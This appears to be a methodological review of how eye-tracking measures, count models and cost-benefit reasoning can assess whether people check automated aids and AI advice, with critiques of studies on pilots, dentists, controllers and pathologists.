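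The increase with the AI mostly shows that dentists used the panel. They could edit the findings there, and a look from the panel to the X-ray might be a check or a search for the right place on the image. A dentist could also compare the AI's marking with the bare image by looking at one tooth while switching the colours off and on. This may be the most direct form of checking, but the count misses it because the gaze doesn't move between areas. A study of verification would need to combine the log of these switches with gaze position. It would also need to record where dentists looked before they turned the AI on, since someone who has already examined the whole X-ray may be able to check the findings from memory. Castner and colleagues suggest that dentists used the AI in roughly this way, as a second reviewer, and they present their measures as evidence about usability.

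Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, recorded the eye movements of 18 professional forecasters as they assessed the risk of flash floods. The four panels of their screen showed a radar image and three maps of flood risk. One map compared rainfall with the amount likely to cause flooding. An automated aid outlined the areas where this map exceeded a threshold, but it drew the outlines in a different panel, over a map of predicted water flow.

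The researchers calculated the share of all gaze exchanges that took place between each of the six pairs of panels. The most relevant pair for verification is the panel with the outlines and the map from which the aid derived them. But the outlines were visible only at certain times and lay over a water-flow map, so a forecaster looking at that panel could have been looking at either. Comparing the outlines with the water-flow map would produce no exchange, since both were in the same panel. The exchanges are therefore evidence of how forecasters used the display, but they provide little evidence of whether forecasters checked the aid.

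Argyle and colleagues found no significant difference in scanning with and without the aid, but their test could not have detected one. It compared the mean of the six shares in each condition. The six shares add up to 100%, so their mean is always 16.7%, however people move their eyes. The reported means were both 0.17, with a p-value of 1.00. A useful test would calculate the relevant pair's share in each recording and compare it between conditions.

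### Modelling the counts

Analysts often calculate one average per person and compare the averages between conditions. This can mislead when people receive different numbers or kinds of output. Suppose users check 90% of simple alarms and 50% of complex diagnoses, whichever version of an aid they have. With 20 alarms and 10 diagnoses, a user checks 23 of 30 outputs, or 77%. With 10 alarms and 20 diagnoses, the figure is 19 of 30, or 63%. The second user seems less careful but checks each kind of output at the same rate. Comparing these averages also gives someone who received two outputs as much weight as someone who received 40.

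A better analysis keeps a separate row of data for each user and output. If y(i,j) is the number of switches that user i made on output j, a suitable count model is

log E[y(i,j)] = log(exposure) + b₀ + b₁ × condition + user(i) + output(j).

E[y(i,j)] is the expected count, and condition is 1 for the new version of the aid and 0 for the old one. The user and output terms allow for some people looking around more than others and some outputs prompting more looking. The exponential of b₁ is the rate ratio, so a value of 1.25 means 25% more switches for the same exposure. A logistic model with the same terms for condition, user and output can be used to analyse whether the user checked each output at all.

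Exposure is 1 if each row describes a single output. If each row covers a whole session, exposure is the number of outputs or minutes, but the model then can't adjust for individual outputs. The shopping experiment used a count model with terms for participant, task and the two experimental conditions, but none for time. Tasks took about 150 seconds when the assistant acted and nearly 180 when it only made recommendations. Someone who switched their gaze at the same rate in both conditions would therefore make about 16% fewer switches when the assistant acted.

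Response time is a risky choice of exposure for single outputs because checking takes time. On message 2, the user made one switch in 2.5 seconds, a rate of 0.4 per second. If the user had read the gauges for 4 seconds instead of 1.5, the rate would have halved to 0.2, even though the check would have been at least as careful. Modeling the count per output and reporting response time separately is safer.

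The simplest count model, the Poisson, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Switches tend to come in bursts, so their variance is often larger, and a Poisson model then gives p-values that are too small. A negative binomial model has an extra parameter for this additional variation. In the worked record, the five counts have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.7, but five messages are too few to establish a pattern.

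Han and colleagues instead added 1 to each count, took the logarithm and fitted a linear model. This reduces the influence of a few very high counts, but the result is no longer a ratio of switches. For example, a doubling from one switch to two becomes an increase from 2 to 3, or 50%. The distortion is small when counts are around six or eight and large when most outputs get one switch or none.

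The study's statistical model allowed for repeated measurements on the same person and adjusted for a rating of each image's difficulty, but had no separate term for each image. This matters most for the finding that people looked back and forth more when the recommendation was wrong. The same six X-rays had the wrong recommendation for every participant, so the 56 participants provided up to 336 trials but only six images. If two or three of those X-rays were unusually ambiguous, people might have looked back and forth more whatever the AI had recommended. A study can solve this by showing each image with correct advice to some people and wrong advice to others. Recruiting more participants would not solve it. The comparison between people with and without the card is less vulnerable, because both groups saw the same images with the same recommendations.

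The effect of a condition can also vary between items. In the code-review study, the AI label added many seconds to complex passages and almost none to very short ones. Khojah and colleagues' model included terms for the participant, the passage and the interaction between passage and label. A count model of cross-checks can include equivalent terms, which would show whether a new interface increases checking in general or only on the outputs that are hardest to verify.

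## Allowing for the reliability of the aid

A user who checks 40% of an aid's messages may be checking too little or too much. To tell which, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking is reasonable, and that standard depends on how often the aid is wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an output pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Here p is the reliability of the aid, d is the probability that a check reveals an error if there is one, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the loss from making the check. L and c must be in the same unit, such as points or minutes of lost work.

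Suppose a check reveals nine out of ten errors (d = 0.9), acting on wrong advice loses 100 points, and looking away from the competing task to check loses 3 points. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 points on average, so it is worth making. At 98%, it saves only 1.8 points and is not worth making. The break-even reliability is 1 − 3/90, or about 96.7%.

If all outputs were alike, the user should therefore check either all of them or none. Real outputs differ, and someone who checks 40% may be picking those where a mistake would be serious. Occasional checks can also help the user notice that the aid has got worse, a benefit the formula leaves out.

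Checking only some of the raw data can also be reasonable. Suppose a glance at a single gauge reveals 60% of errors and carries a 1-point penalty. With the 98% reliable aid, the glance saves 1.2 points on average, so it is worth making even though a complete check is not.

Checking can also harm performance if users misread the data and reject correct advice. If they reject 2% of correct outputs and lose 100 points each time, users of the 95% reliable aid lose an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 points per check. This reduces the saving per check from 4.5 to 2.6 points, which is less than the check costs.

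p should be the reliability of the particular kind of output. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives the example of an aid that judges 100 cases, 40 of which contain a real signal. It raises 32 true alarms and 24 false ones, misses 8 signals and is correctly silent 36 times. Overall it is right 68% of the time, but only 57% of its alarms are true (the positive predictive value), while 82% of its silences are correct (the negative predictive value). A user therefore has more reason to check an alarm than a silence, unless a missed signal would be much more harmful than a false alarm.

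### Few looks are not proof of complacency

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. In their view, people are complacent only if they look at the raw data less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer will miss some failures, because they have several displays to watch and will sometimes be looking at another one. In the example with the 98% reliable aid, a user who never checks will follow every wrong output but is still using their time well.

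One reply, from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, is that some tasks provide the standard, as the lists of necessary readings did in the AutoCAMS experiments. But such a list shows only what a complete check involves, and a complete check may not be worth making. Participants who opened too few readings failed to follow their instructions, but they did not necessarily use their time poorly.

Users also rarely know the aid's true reliability. With the losses assumed above, a check would save 16.2 points at the 82% reliability that Skitka's participants estimated, but only 5.4 points at the actual 94%. A study should state whether its standard uses the estimated or the actual reliability, because someone can behave sensibly given a mistaken belief.

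The choice of cost function also matters. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled the best way to divide looks in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. By contrast, *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) used modelling to argue that people should adapt their decision strategy to the reliability of the information. The formula above is consistent with the 2018 paper, since the benefit of a check is proportional to 1 − p.

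Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently but improved over time. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring, since growing complacency should have made it worse. This shows that a standard is useful, but the conclusion depends on accepting a standard that does not vary with reliability.

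### Reliance and compliance

Two aids with the same overall reliability can affect checking differently if one mostly misses problems and the other mostly raises false alarms. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) explains why using Joachim Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance. Reliance is how a user behaves while the alert is silent. A user who relies fully on the aid assumes the alert will sound if anything goes wrong and does not check the raw data. Compliance is how a user behaves when the alert sounds. A fully compliant user drops other tasks and attends to the alert at once.

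Misses should reduce reliance, because users can no longer assume that all is well when the aid is silent. The gaze record would then show more dwell time on the raw data between alerts and more moves from the competing task straight to the raw data (T to R). False alarms should reduce compliance, which would show most clearly as a longer delay between the alert and the first look at R.

The effect of false alarms on the share of alerts checked is harder to predict. As users become less compliant, some may start checking alerts that they would previously have acted on at once, which raises the share, while others may start ignoring alerts that they would previously have checked, which lowers it.

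Studies also define "compliance" differently. Wickens and colleagues treat a quick look at the gauges after an alert as a sign of compliance. Schuler measures blind compliance, which means reporting a threat after an alarm without checking it, so the same look would be evidence against blind compliance. A reader comparing the two studies therefore has to compare what people did.

### Student pilots with four kinds of aid

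Wickens and colleagues recruited 39 student pilots to fly a simulated drone. The pilots had to follow a route, search a camera image for small camouflaged targets and watch gauges that showed the health of the aircraft's systems. Each pilot faced ten system failures, which lasted 30 seconds unless the pilot responded.

One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that announced failures with a sound. One of these aids was perfect and the other two were 60% reliable. The aid prone to false alarms made three false alarms and missed one failure, while the aid prone to misses made one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur.

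| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Dwell on the camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Dwell on the navigation display | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Dwell on the message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Sum of the four | 103.8% | 110.2% | 108.9% | 111.1% |
| First look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
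| Response to a failure | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The dwell times come from quiet periods and the last three rows from busy ones. The time to the first look starts at the alert, or at the failure for pilots without an aid.

The results mostly fit the distinction between reliance and compliance. Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures spent more than three times the share of their time looking at the gauges that pilots with a perfect aid did, but were just as quick to look when an alert sounded. Pilots whose aid raised false alarms took about 16 seconds to look.

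False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance, since pilots looked at the gauges twice as much as with the perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms made pilots distrust the aid in general. This aid also missed one failure, which may have contributed. Schuler describes a cleaner comparison by Dixon and colleagues, in which each imperfect aid made only one type of error. Misses affected reliance, and false alarms affected both reliance and compliance.

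The published dwell percentages add up to more than 100% in every group, which is impossible if the areas were separate and the percentages shared a denominator. Without the message box, three of the four sums are between 99% and 100%, so the message box percentages may have had a different denominator. Rescaling each column to 100% changes the gauge figures to 12.5%, 5.2%, 10.4% and 16.7%. The order of the groups stays the same, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

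The samples were also small. Judging from the degrees of freedom, the dwell analysis included about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The published p-value for the difference in gauge dwell between the two imperfect aids is 0.03, but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The evidence that a perfect aid makes pilots look at the gauges less is much stronger.

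Wickens and colleagues also inferred how long pilots examined the gauges after a false-alarm-prone alert. On average, pilots responded about 19 seconds later than with the perfect aid, but their first look came only 11.5 seconds later. The researchers attributed the remaining 7.5 seconds to pilots examining the raw data to make sure that the alert was true.

This is plausible, but the subtraction is not a good way to measure it. Pilots without an aid could detect a failure only by looking at the gauges, yet their average first look (19 seconds) came after their average response (11.5 seconds), so the two averages can't describe the same set of failures. The same subtraction would give about 10.5 seconds of extra examination with the miss-prone aid, even though its alerts were more trustworthy. That figure probably includes the time pilots took to notice failures that the aid had missed. A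 better measure would be how long pilots looked at the gauges between each alert and their response to it.

Because the alerts were sounds, there was no advice area (A) for the gaze to leave, so none of these results concern transitions from the advice to the raw data. For an auditory aid, the delay to the first look at the raw data and the share of alerts followed by such a look can replace the A-to-R cell of the matrix.

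### Visits and fixations in other experiments

Lu and Sarter (2019) also varied reliability while tracking people's eyes. Their participants searched six video feeds from simulated drones for targets, using automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. They looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. This shows that they noticed the difference and shifted their attention, but visits and dwell time can't show what they were comparing. Someone who keeps returning to a feed may be checking a target that the automation has marked or searching for one it has missed.

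Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied air traffic controllers using an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers who missed it had made fewer fixations on the radar display than those who detected it. The radar display showed the raw data, so the finding links omission errors to less looking at the raw data. However, the finding is about the number of fixations, not transitions, and when the aid misses a conflict there is no alert for a transition to start from.

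A controller who has noticed a conflict has a reason to keep looking at the two aircraft, so extra fixations can be a result of noticing as well as a cause. Fixations made before anyone noticed the conflict are therefore better evidence that too little looking caused the misses.

### How often people check at different reliabilities

Schuler pooled experiments in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. As the share of alarms that were true rose by ten percentage points, the share of alarms that people checked fell by about five. As the share of silences that were correct rose by ten points, the share of silences that people checked fell by nine. The difference between these slopes was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The evidence is limited, because only three of the 22 articles reported how often people checked alarms and only two reported how often they checked silences.

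People may also seem more sensitive to misses than they are, because silences are usually right much more often than alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which blind compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. But the chance of error rose by a similar factor in both cases, from 10% to 30% for alarms (3 times as high) and from 2% to 7% for silences (3.5 times as high). The benefit of a check is proportional to 1 − p, so it makes sense to compare the chances of error as well as the reliabilities.

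Schuler's own experiment allows a comparison with the best possible strategy. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, each completed 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid reported whether four images contained a threat. The screen showed either the tracking task or the images, and switching took half a second. The log of switches is therefore a good record of whether someone opened the raw data, but not of where they looked.

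| Share of alarms that were true | Alarms checked, first 25 trials | Alarms checked, last 25 trials | Silences checked, last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% | 59% | 33% |
| 33% | 63% | 54% | 37% |
| 46% | 85% | 65% | 66% |
| 57% | 65% | 40% | 31% |
| 67% | 65% | 44% | 55% |

When more than half of an aid's alarms are false, ignoring them is better than following them, so the benefit of checking should be measured against ignoring them. That benefit is greatest when about half the alarms are true. In this experiment, a correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points. A person who ignored every alarm in the 46% group would have been right 54% of the time, so checking could add at most 0.46 × 5 = 2.3 points per alarm. But people earned an average of 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials in which they opened the images, so checking lost more points than it could gain in every group.

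People nevertheless checked many alarms, although every group checked fewer by the end. They may have learned that checking wasn't worthwhile. If so, a low checking rate in the last 25 trials would reflect good judgement, and a researcher would be wrong to treat it as complacency.

The 46% group checked the most alarms, as expected if people check most when they are least certain. But it also checked the most silences, even though its silences were right 87% of the time, more often than those of the two groups below it in the table. The group may have contained more people who liked to check. Individual rates varied so widely that the average for 25 people has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

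### What transition entropy should do as reliability falls

In the simple checking model described earlier, GTE peaks when the user checks 43% of messages. If people check more as the aid gets worse, GTE should therefore rise and then fall. The table shows this for invented checking rates.

| Reliability of the aid | Proportion of messages checked (q) | GTE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1 | 0.22 |
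| 95% | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.16 |

A study that compared only the 98% and 60% aids would find slightly lower GTE with the 60% aid, even though its users checked nine times as often, while a study of the 98% and 95% aids would find a large increase. An experiment needs at least three levels of reliability to detect a curve of this shape. It also needs the row probability from A to R, which shows which side of the peak people are on. If the aid becomes so poor that people ignore it, q falls and GTE moves back along the same curve.

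Misses can also raise GTE by changing where users look when they leave the tracking task. Suppose a user checks every message, so that GTE is zero. The aid then misses a few faults, and the user starts looking straight from the tracking task to the gauges a quarter of the times they leave it. GTE rises to 0.30 bits, even though the user still checks every message. The increase comes from the tracking row of the matrix, so reporting each row's probabilities would reveal the cause.

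Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, measured entropy at different levels of automation reliability. Their 48 participants did four flight-like tasks at once. One of these, tracking with a joystick, was fully automated, automated with failures half of the time, or manual.

| Tracking task | Transition entropy | Switches between tasks | Fixations on tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automation | 0.59 | 367 | 234 |
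| Unreliable automation | 0.65 | 469 | 465 |
| Manual | 0.65 | 485 | 476 |

Stationary entropy did not depend on reliability. Each record has hundreds of switches, so the bias that affects short records is much too small to explain the difference in transition entropy.

Entropy rose, as the model predicts for a first drop in reliability, but this is weak evidence about checking. Each area covered a whole task, so the transitions were between tasks, not from advice to raw data. When the automation failed, participants had to do the tracking themselves, so they would have looked back at the tracking task even if they never checked the automation. This probably explains why unreliable automation produced nearly the same figures as manual control.

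The experiment also rewarded particular patterns of looking, by giving participants a score after each trial based on how often they had switched between tasks. Some conditions rewarded frequent switching and others rewarded staying on the tracking task. Each level of reliability had both kinds of condition, so the scoring alone does not explain the difference between the levels. But the figures can't be taken to show what people would do without such feedback.

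### Raising the stakes

A larger loss makes checking worthwhile at higher reliabilities. If users in the opening example lost 200 points instead of 100 for acting on wrong advice, the break-even reliability would rise from 96.7% to 98.3%, and the user of the 98% aid should start checking.

An experiment can easily increase the burden of checking at the same time. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, had 40 people do a tracking task while monitoring gauges with an alarm that was right 70% of the time. They warned half the participants that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, but did not carry out the threat. The warned participants perceived more risk, averaging 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the others.

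But the warning applied to performance in general, so it raised both the loss from an error on the gauges (L) and the loss from looking away from the tracking task (c). We therefore can't tell from the formula whether people should have checked more. An experiment meant to raise L alone should penalize only errors on the aided task.

When tracking was harder, trust in the alarm's performance was slightly higher among people who had received the warning and slightly lower among those who had not. This does not show how much either group checked.

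Sato and colleagues also counted eye movements between areas, but, as in the similar study by Cui and colleagues, the alarm light and the gauges shared one area, so the count left out movements between them. All of the aid's errors were false alarms, so participants never had to catch a failure that it missed.

A reanalysis of these data by Yamani and colleagues found that people who trusted the alarm's performance more had higher transition entropy. The areas of interest did not separate advice from evidence, so this result does not show that trust makes people check more or makes their checking less organised.

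### When an unreliable aid issues more alerts

Changing an aid's reliability often changes how many alerts it issues. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft while they did a tracking task. The basic version of the aid made 20 errors in 80 cases in both experiments. In the first experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms. The second experiment used a lower alert threshold, which changed the errors to 4 misses and 16 false alarms and raised the number of alerts from 46 to 58.

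A raw count of moves from A to R tends to rise with the number of alerts, so it could increase even if false alarms led pilots to check a smaller share of alerts. If each check involves one move, a pilot who checks half of 46 alerts makes 23 moves, while one who checks 45% of 58 alerts makes about 26.

Pilots tracked better with the aid that missed fewer conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe took this as a sign that pilots relied on that aid more and watched the traffic display less while the aid was silent. They inferred this from tracking errors, and the two experiments used different pilots. The extra alerts could also have made tracking worse, since each one interrupts the task.

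A less reliable aid can give fewer alerts. In Schuler's experiment, the group with the least trustworthy alarms received 44 alarms in 100 trials, and the group with the most trustworthy alarms received 60. Schuler varied how many trials contained a real threat but kept the aid's ability to detect threats the same. A person who checked 60% of alarms would have made about 26 checks in the first group and 36 in the second, so a raw count would have made the second group look more careful.

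Dividing by the number of alerts removes this problem. Researchers can also try to hold the number constant, but this limits which errors they can vary, because

alerts = real faults − misses + false alarms.

If the numbers of faults and alerts are fixed, every additional false alarm requires an additional miss. This design can compare a good aid with a bad one, but it can't separate the effects of the two types of error. To vary false alarms alone, the researcher has to let either the number of alerts or the number of faults change. It is usually better to let the number of alerts change and analyse each alert separately, because fewer real faults would also give users less reason to look at the gauges when there is no alert.

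## Allowing for workload and time pressure

Work can speed up because more outputs arrive, the user has less time for each one, or a competing task requires more attention. These changes often occur together in real jobs, but they affect measures of checking differently.

Suppose 10 messages arrive each minute and the user checks 8 of them. The pace then doubles to 20 messages a minute, and the user checks 12. The table is based on a user who looks at every message, spends 1.5 seconds on the gauges for each check, and otherwise watches the tracking task.

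| | 10 messages a minute | 20 messages a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute | 8 | 12 |
| Dwell time on the gauges | 20% | 30% |
| Share of messages checked | 80% | 60% |
| Row probability from A to R | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A-to-R moves as a share of all transitions | 29% | 23% |
| GTE | 0.26 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Unchecked messages per minute | 2 | 8 |

Checks per minute and dwell time both rise by half, although the user has become less likely to check any given message. The share of messages checked and the row probability both show this decline. The share of all transitions also falls here, but it is less reliable because it can rise simply when there are more messages. If the user had kept checking 80% of messages and had also made five routine trips a minute from the tracking task to the gauges, it would have risen from 21% to 24%.

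The number of unchecked messages per minute matters when estimating risk. If 5% of messages are wrong and the user is equally likely to check right and wrong ones, a wrong message goes unchecked about once every 10 minutes at the slower pace and once every 2.5 minutes at the faster one.

Users may also cope with a faster pace by ignoring some messages. Suppose the user looked at only 15 of the 20 messages and checked 12 of those. The share of all messages checked is still 60%, but the row probability from A to R is 12/15, or 0.80, the same as before. This user checks the messages they read as often as before but no longer reads all of them. Unread messages can lead to commission errors if the aid acts on them anyway, but not if they expire harmlessly. A study should therefore report how many outputs appeared, how many the user looked at and how many the user acted on.

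### Less time for each output

A deadline limits how complete a check can be. Suppose a diagnosis needs three gauges, and a user takes 1 second to read the message, 0.8 seconds to read each gauge and 0.5 seconds to press the button. A complete check takes 3.9 seconds. With a 3-second deadline, the user has time to read only one gauge, so coverage can't exceed 1/3 at that reading speed. A low score then reflects the deadline more than the user's attitude to the aid.

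The untimed condition can provide a fairer comparison. Suppose a user without a deadline checks 80 of 100 messages but finishes only 55 of those checks within 3 seconds. If the user kept the same pace under a 3-second deadline, we would expect a checking rate of 55%. A rate of 60% would suggest that the user sped up to fit in more checks, even though it is lower than the original 80%.

Shorter decision windows also contain fewer routine glances. If a user glances at the gauges at random moments, on average once every 10 seconds, a 6-second window has a 45% chance of containing a glance and a 3-second window has a 26% chance. A user who deliberately checks half of the messages would appear to check 73% with the longer window and 63% with the shorter one. The correction for routine glances described earlier removes this difference if the researcher estimates the glance rate separately for each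 window length.

When messages arrive faster than the user can respond, their windows overlap, and one look at the gauges may fall within two windows. If each message concerns a different gauge, giving each gauge its own area of interest resolves most of these cases. Otherwise the researcher needs a rule, such as assigning the look to the message the user read last, and should report how many looks the rule affected.

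### More demanding competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence on competing tasks. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The automation's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

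When participants had other tasks to do, they noticed 33% of the automation's failures if its reliability was constant and 82% if it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed almost all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. Constant reliability therefore seems to make people less watchful mainly when they have something else to do.

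These failures were misses, so the relevant looks would have been unprompted. Parasuraman and colleagues measured detection, not eye movements. If the experiment were repeated with an eye tracker, removing the competing tasks would also remove their areas from the matrix. If only A and R remain, every move from A must go to R once visits are merged, so the row probability is 1 and GTE is zero, however carefully the person checks. The share of messages checked and the number of looks at R before each failure would still be comparable with and without the competing tasks.

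In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They noticed fewer automation failures when the workload was high, and they failed to notice misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. They divided their gaze almost equally among the displays throughout, but they could have done this whether they checked the displays often or rarely, so it doesn't explain why detection got worse. Explaining that would require measuring the time they spent looking at the displays or the number of looks before each failure.

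### Dwell time and trust when tracking is harder

A series of experiments with the gauges and the 70% reliable alarm described earlier varied the competing task more finely, by making the joystick target drift faster or slower. In the first, Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that when tracking was hard, people looked at the monitoring display less and trusted the alarm less, although it was equally reliable in both conditions.

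In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) added a fuel-management task and varied which task people prioritised. They analysed data from 34 people.

| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell on tracking | 32% | 46% |
| Dwell on fuel management | 45% | 36% |
| Dwell on monitoring | 13% | 11% |
| First response to a true alarm | 2.83 s | 3.34 s |
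| First response to a false alarm | 3.09 s | 3.62 s |
| Errors on true alarms | 6% | 9% |
| Trust in the alarm's performance (5 to 60) | 44.18 | 41.62 |

(The article's text gives the two trust averages in the opposite order, but its averages for the separate groups show that trust was lower with hard tracking.)

Most of the extra time for tracking came from fuel management. Dwell time on monitoring fell by only two percentage points. People also took half a second longer to respond to alarms, but they may have spent that time finishing a correction with the joystick rather than examining the gauges. This is another reason not to divide cross-checks by response time.

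Instructions about priorities had a larger effect on monitoring than task difficulty did. People who were told to put tracking first spent 10% of their time on the monitoring display, compared with 14% for the "equal priority" group. But the second group was given a tracking target looser than their own performance in practice, so the instruction may have encouraged them to neglect tracking. A study that varies workload should report exactly what participants were told about priorities, since people who receive no instruction will set their own.

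When tracking was hard, trust fell only in the "equal priority" group, from 45.53 to 40.41. In the group that put tracking first, it was 42.82 in both conditions. Sato and colleagues suggest that people who look at the alarm less get a less accurate impression of how well it works. In this experiment, lower trust went with less looking at the monitoring display, so a fall in trust under load is not a sign that people are checking more.

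The same joystick settings don't always produce the same workload. In the 2019 experiment by Sato and colleagues, people rated their workload at 49.8 with easy tracking and 51.7 with hard tracking, and their dwell time on monitoring did not clearly change. In the 2022 experiment, the ratings were 66 and 77 on the same scale. The 2022 experiment added a fuel-management task and also had 40 alarms in each 20-minute block instead of 20, so comparing the two experiments can't separate the effects of these changes.

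### Entropy when tracking is harder or interruptions are more frequent

In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) replaced fuel management with a communication task, in which people had to retune a radio when they heard a message. Some people heard 4 messages in each 20-minute trial and others heard 16. Trust in the alarm was again lower when tracking was hard, but the number of interruptions did not affect it.

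Cui and colleagues calculated entropy from these recordings. With hard tracking, GTE was 0.19 and SGE was 0.58. With easy tracking, they were 0.23 and 0.72. Cui and colleagues concluded that people's scanning becomes more restricted and predictable as load increases.

This may be right, but longer looks at the tracking task would have the same effect on a matrix that includes self-transitions, as theirs probably did. In the 60-second record used earlier, every visit has three fixations. Raising this to six for visits to the tracking task lowers GTE from 1.20 to 0.96 bits and SGE from 1.58 to 1.44 bits, although the order of visits is unchanged. Participants were much less likely to look away from the tracking task when it was hard. Their probability of leaving the monitoring display hardly changed, which suggests that they visited it less often but did not shorten each visit.

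Both entropies were higher with 16 interruptions than with 4. Cui and colleagues thought it unlikely that people simply looking at the radio display whenever a message played explained the increase, partly because such looks are predictable and should therefore lower GTE. But the matrix contains no information about sounds, so looks prompted by messages can still raise GTE. Suppose a user alternates between tracking and monitoring, and looks at the radio only when a message arrives. GTE is 0.14 bits if one in 20 departures from tracking goes to the radio, and 0.36 bits if four in 20 do.

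They also argued that 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each could hardly affect the average for a 20-minute trial. But those messages total six minutes, or 30% of the trial, so reacting to them could explain at least part of the rise in entropy. A matrix that excludes the periods when a message is playing would help to show how much.

GTE averaged 0.22 with frequent interruptions and 0.19 with infrequent ones. The printed SGE averages for the same comparison are 0.72 and 0.58, identical to those for easy and hard tracking. The match looks like a copying error, but it may be a coincidence. The published effect size is 0.21 for both comparisons, which, together with the test statistics, implies that SGE changed by almost the same amount in each. Anyone pooling these averages should still check them against the original data.

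These results do not show whether checking changed, because the alarm lights and the gauges shared one area of interest. The task also forced some checking, because the alarm did not identify the faulty gauge and people had to look at the gauges to find it. Even with separate areas, many gaze shifts from the lights to the gauges would have been searches for the faulty gauge.

In another respect, the design was well suited to studying load because every condition had the same number of alarms. Even raw counts of cross-checks would therefore have been comparable. By contrast, the drone study described earlier reported delays from busy periods but dwell times from quiet ones, so its figures can't show how load changed either measure.

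### When the aid acts unless the user objects

Some aids carry out their own recommendation after a short interval unless the user stops them. Sheridan and Verplank's widely used scale of automation levels, which *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation* (Sato, 2020) reproduces, has a separate level for this. One level down, the aid acts only if the user approves. Moving between these levels therefore changes the time available as well as the amount of automation.

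This makes it difficult to interpret *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which used an earlier version of the AutoCAMS life-support simulation. The least automated aid guided users through fault-finding, another gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair, and the most automated one also carried out the repair unless the user vetoed it. When the aid failed completely, in 10% of trials, users of the most automated aid coped better than users of the one that only advised. They had also spent more time cross-checking diagnoses while the aid worked. Lorenz and colleagues suggested that not having to carry out repairs left them free to examine the fault.

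Manzey and colleagues pointed out that the fixed veto interval put users of the most automated aid under different time pressure from the others, and that practice effects were also strong. The interval could have increased checking because users had to wait for the repair anyway, so they gained nothing by deciding early and had time to look at the gauges. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, the most automated aid required confirmation and did not lead to longer or more complete checks. This is consistent with the interval having mattered, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

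A better design would give every aid the same interval before any action can occur, or test each level of automation with both a short and a long interval. The veto interval should also count as the decision window, since the user can prevent an error until it ends. Doing nothing counts as accepting the advice, so there is no button press to show when a user who accepts it decided.

### Experiments with deadlines

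Research on AI advice under time pressure has mostly measured how far people follow the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Under time pressure this rate did not rise, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied on the AI more.

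One measure of reliance divides the distance between the first and final estimates by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert's final answer is 55%, reliance is 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75. An expert who carefully re-examined the image and arrived at 55% would get the same score as one who barely looked at it. Estimates also vary between sessions for reasons unrelated to advice, so an expert who ignored the AI but happened to say 50% the second time would score 0.5.

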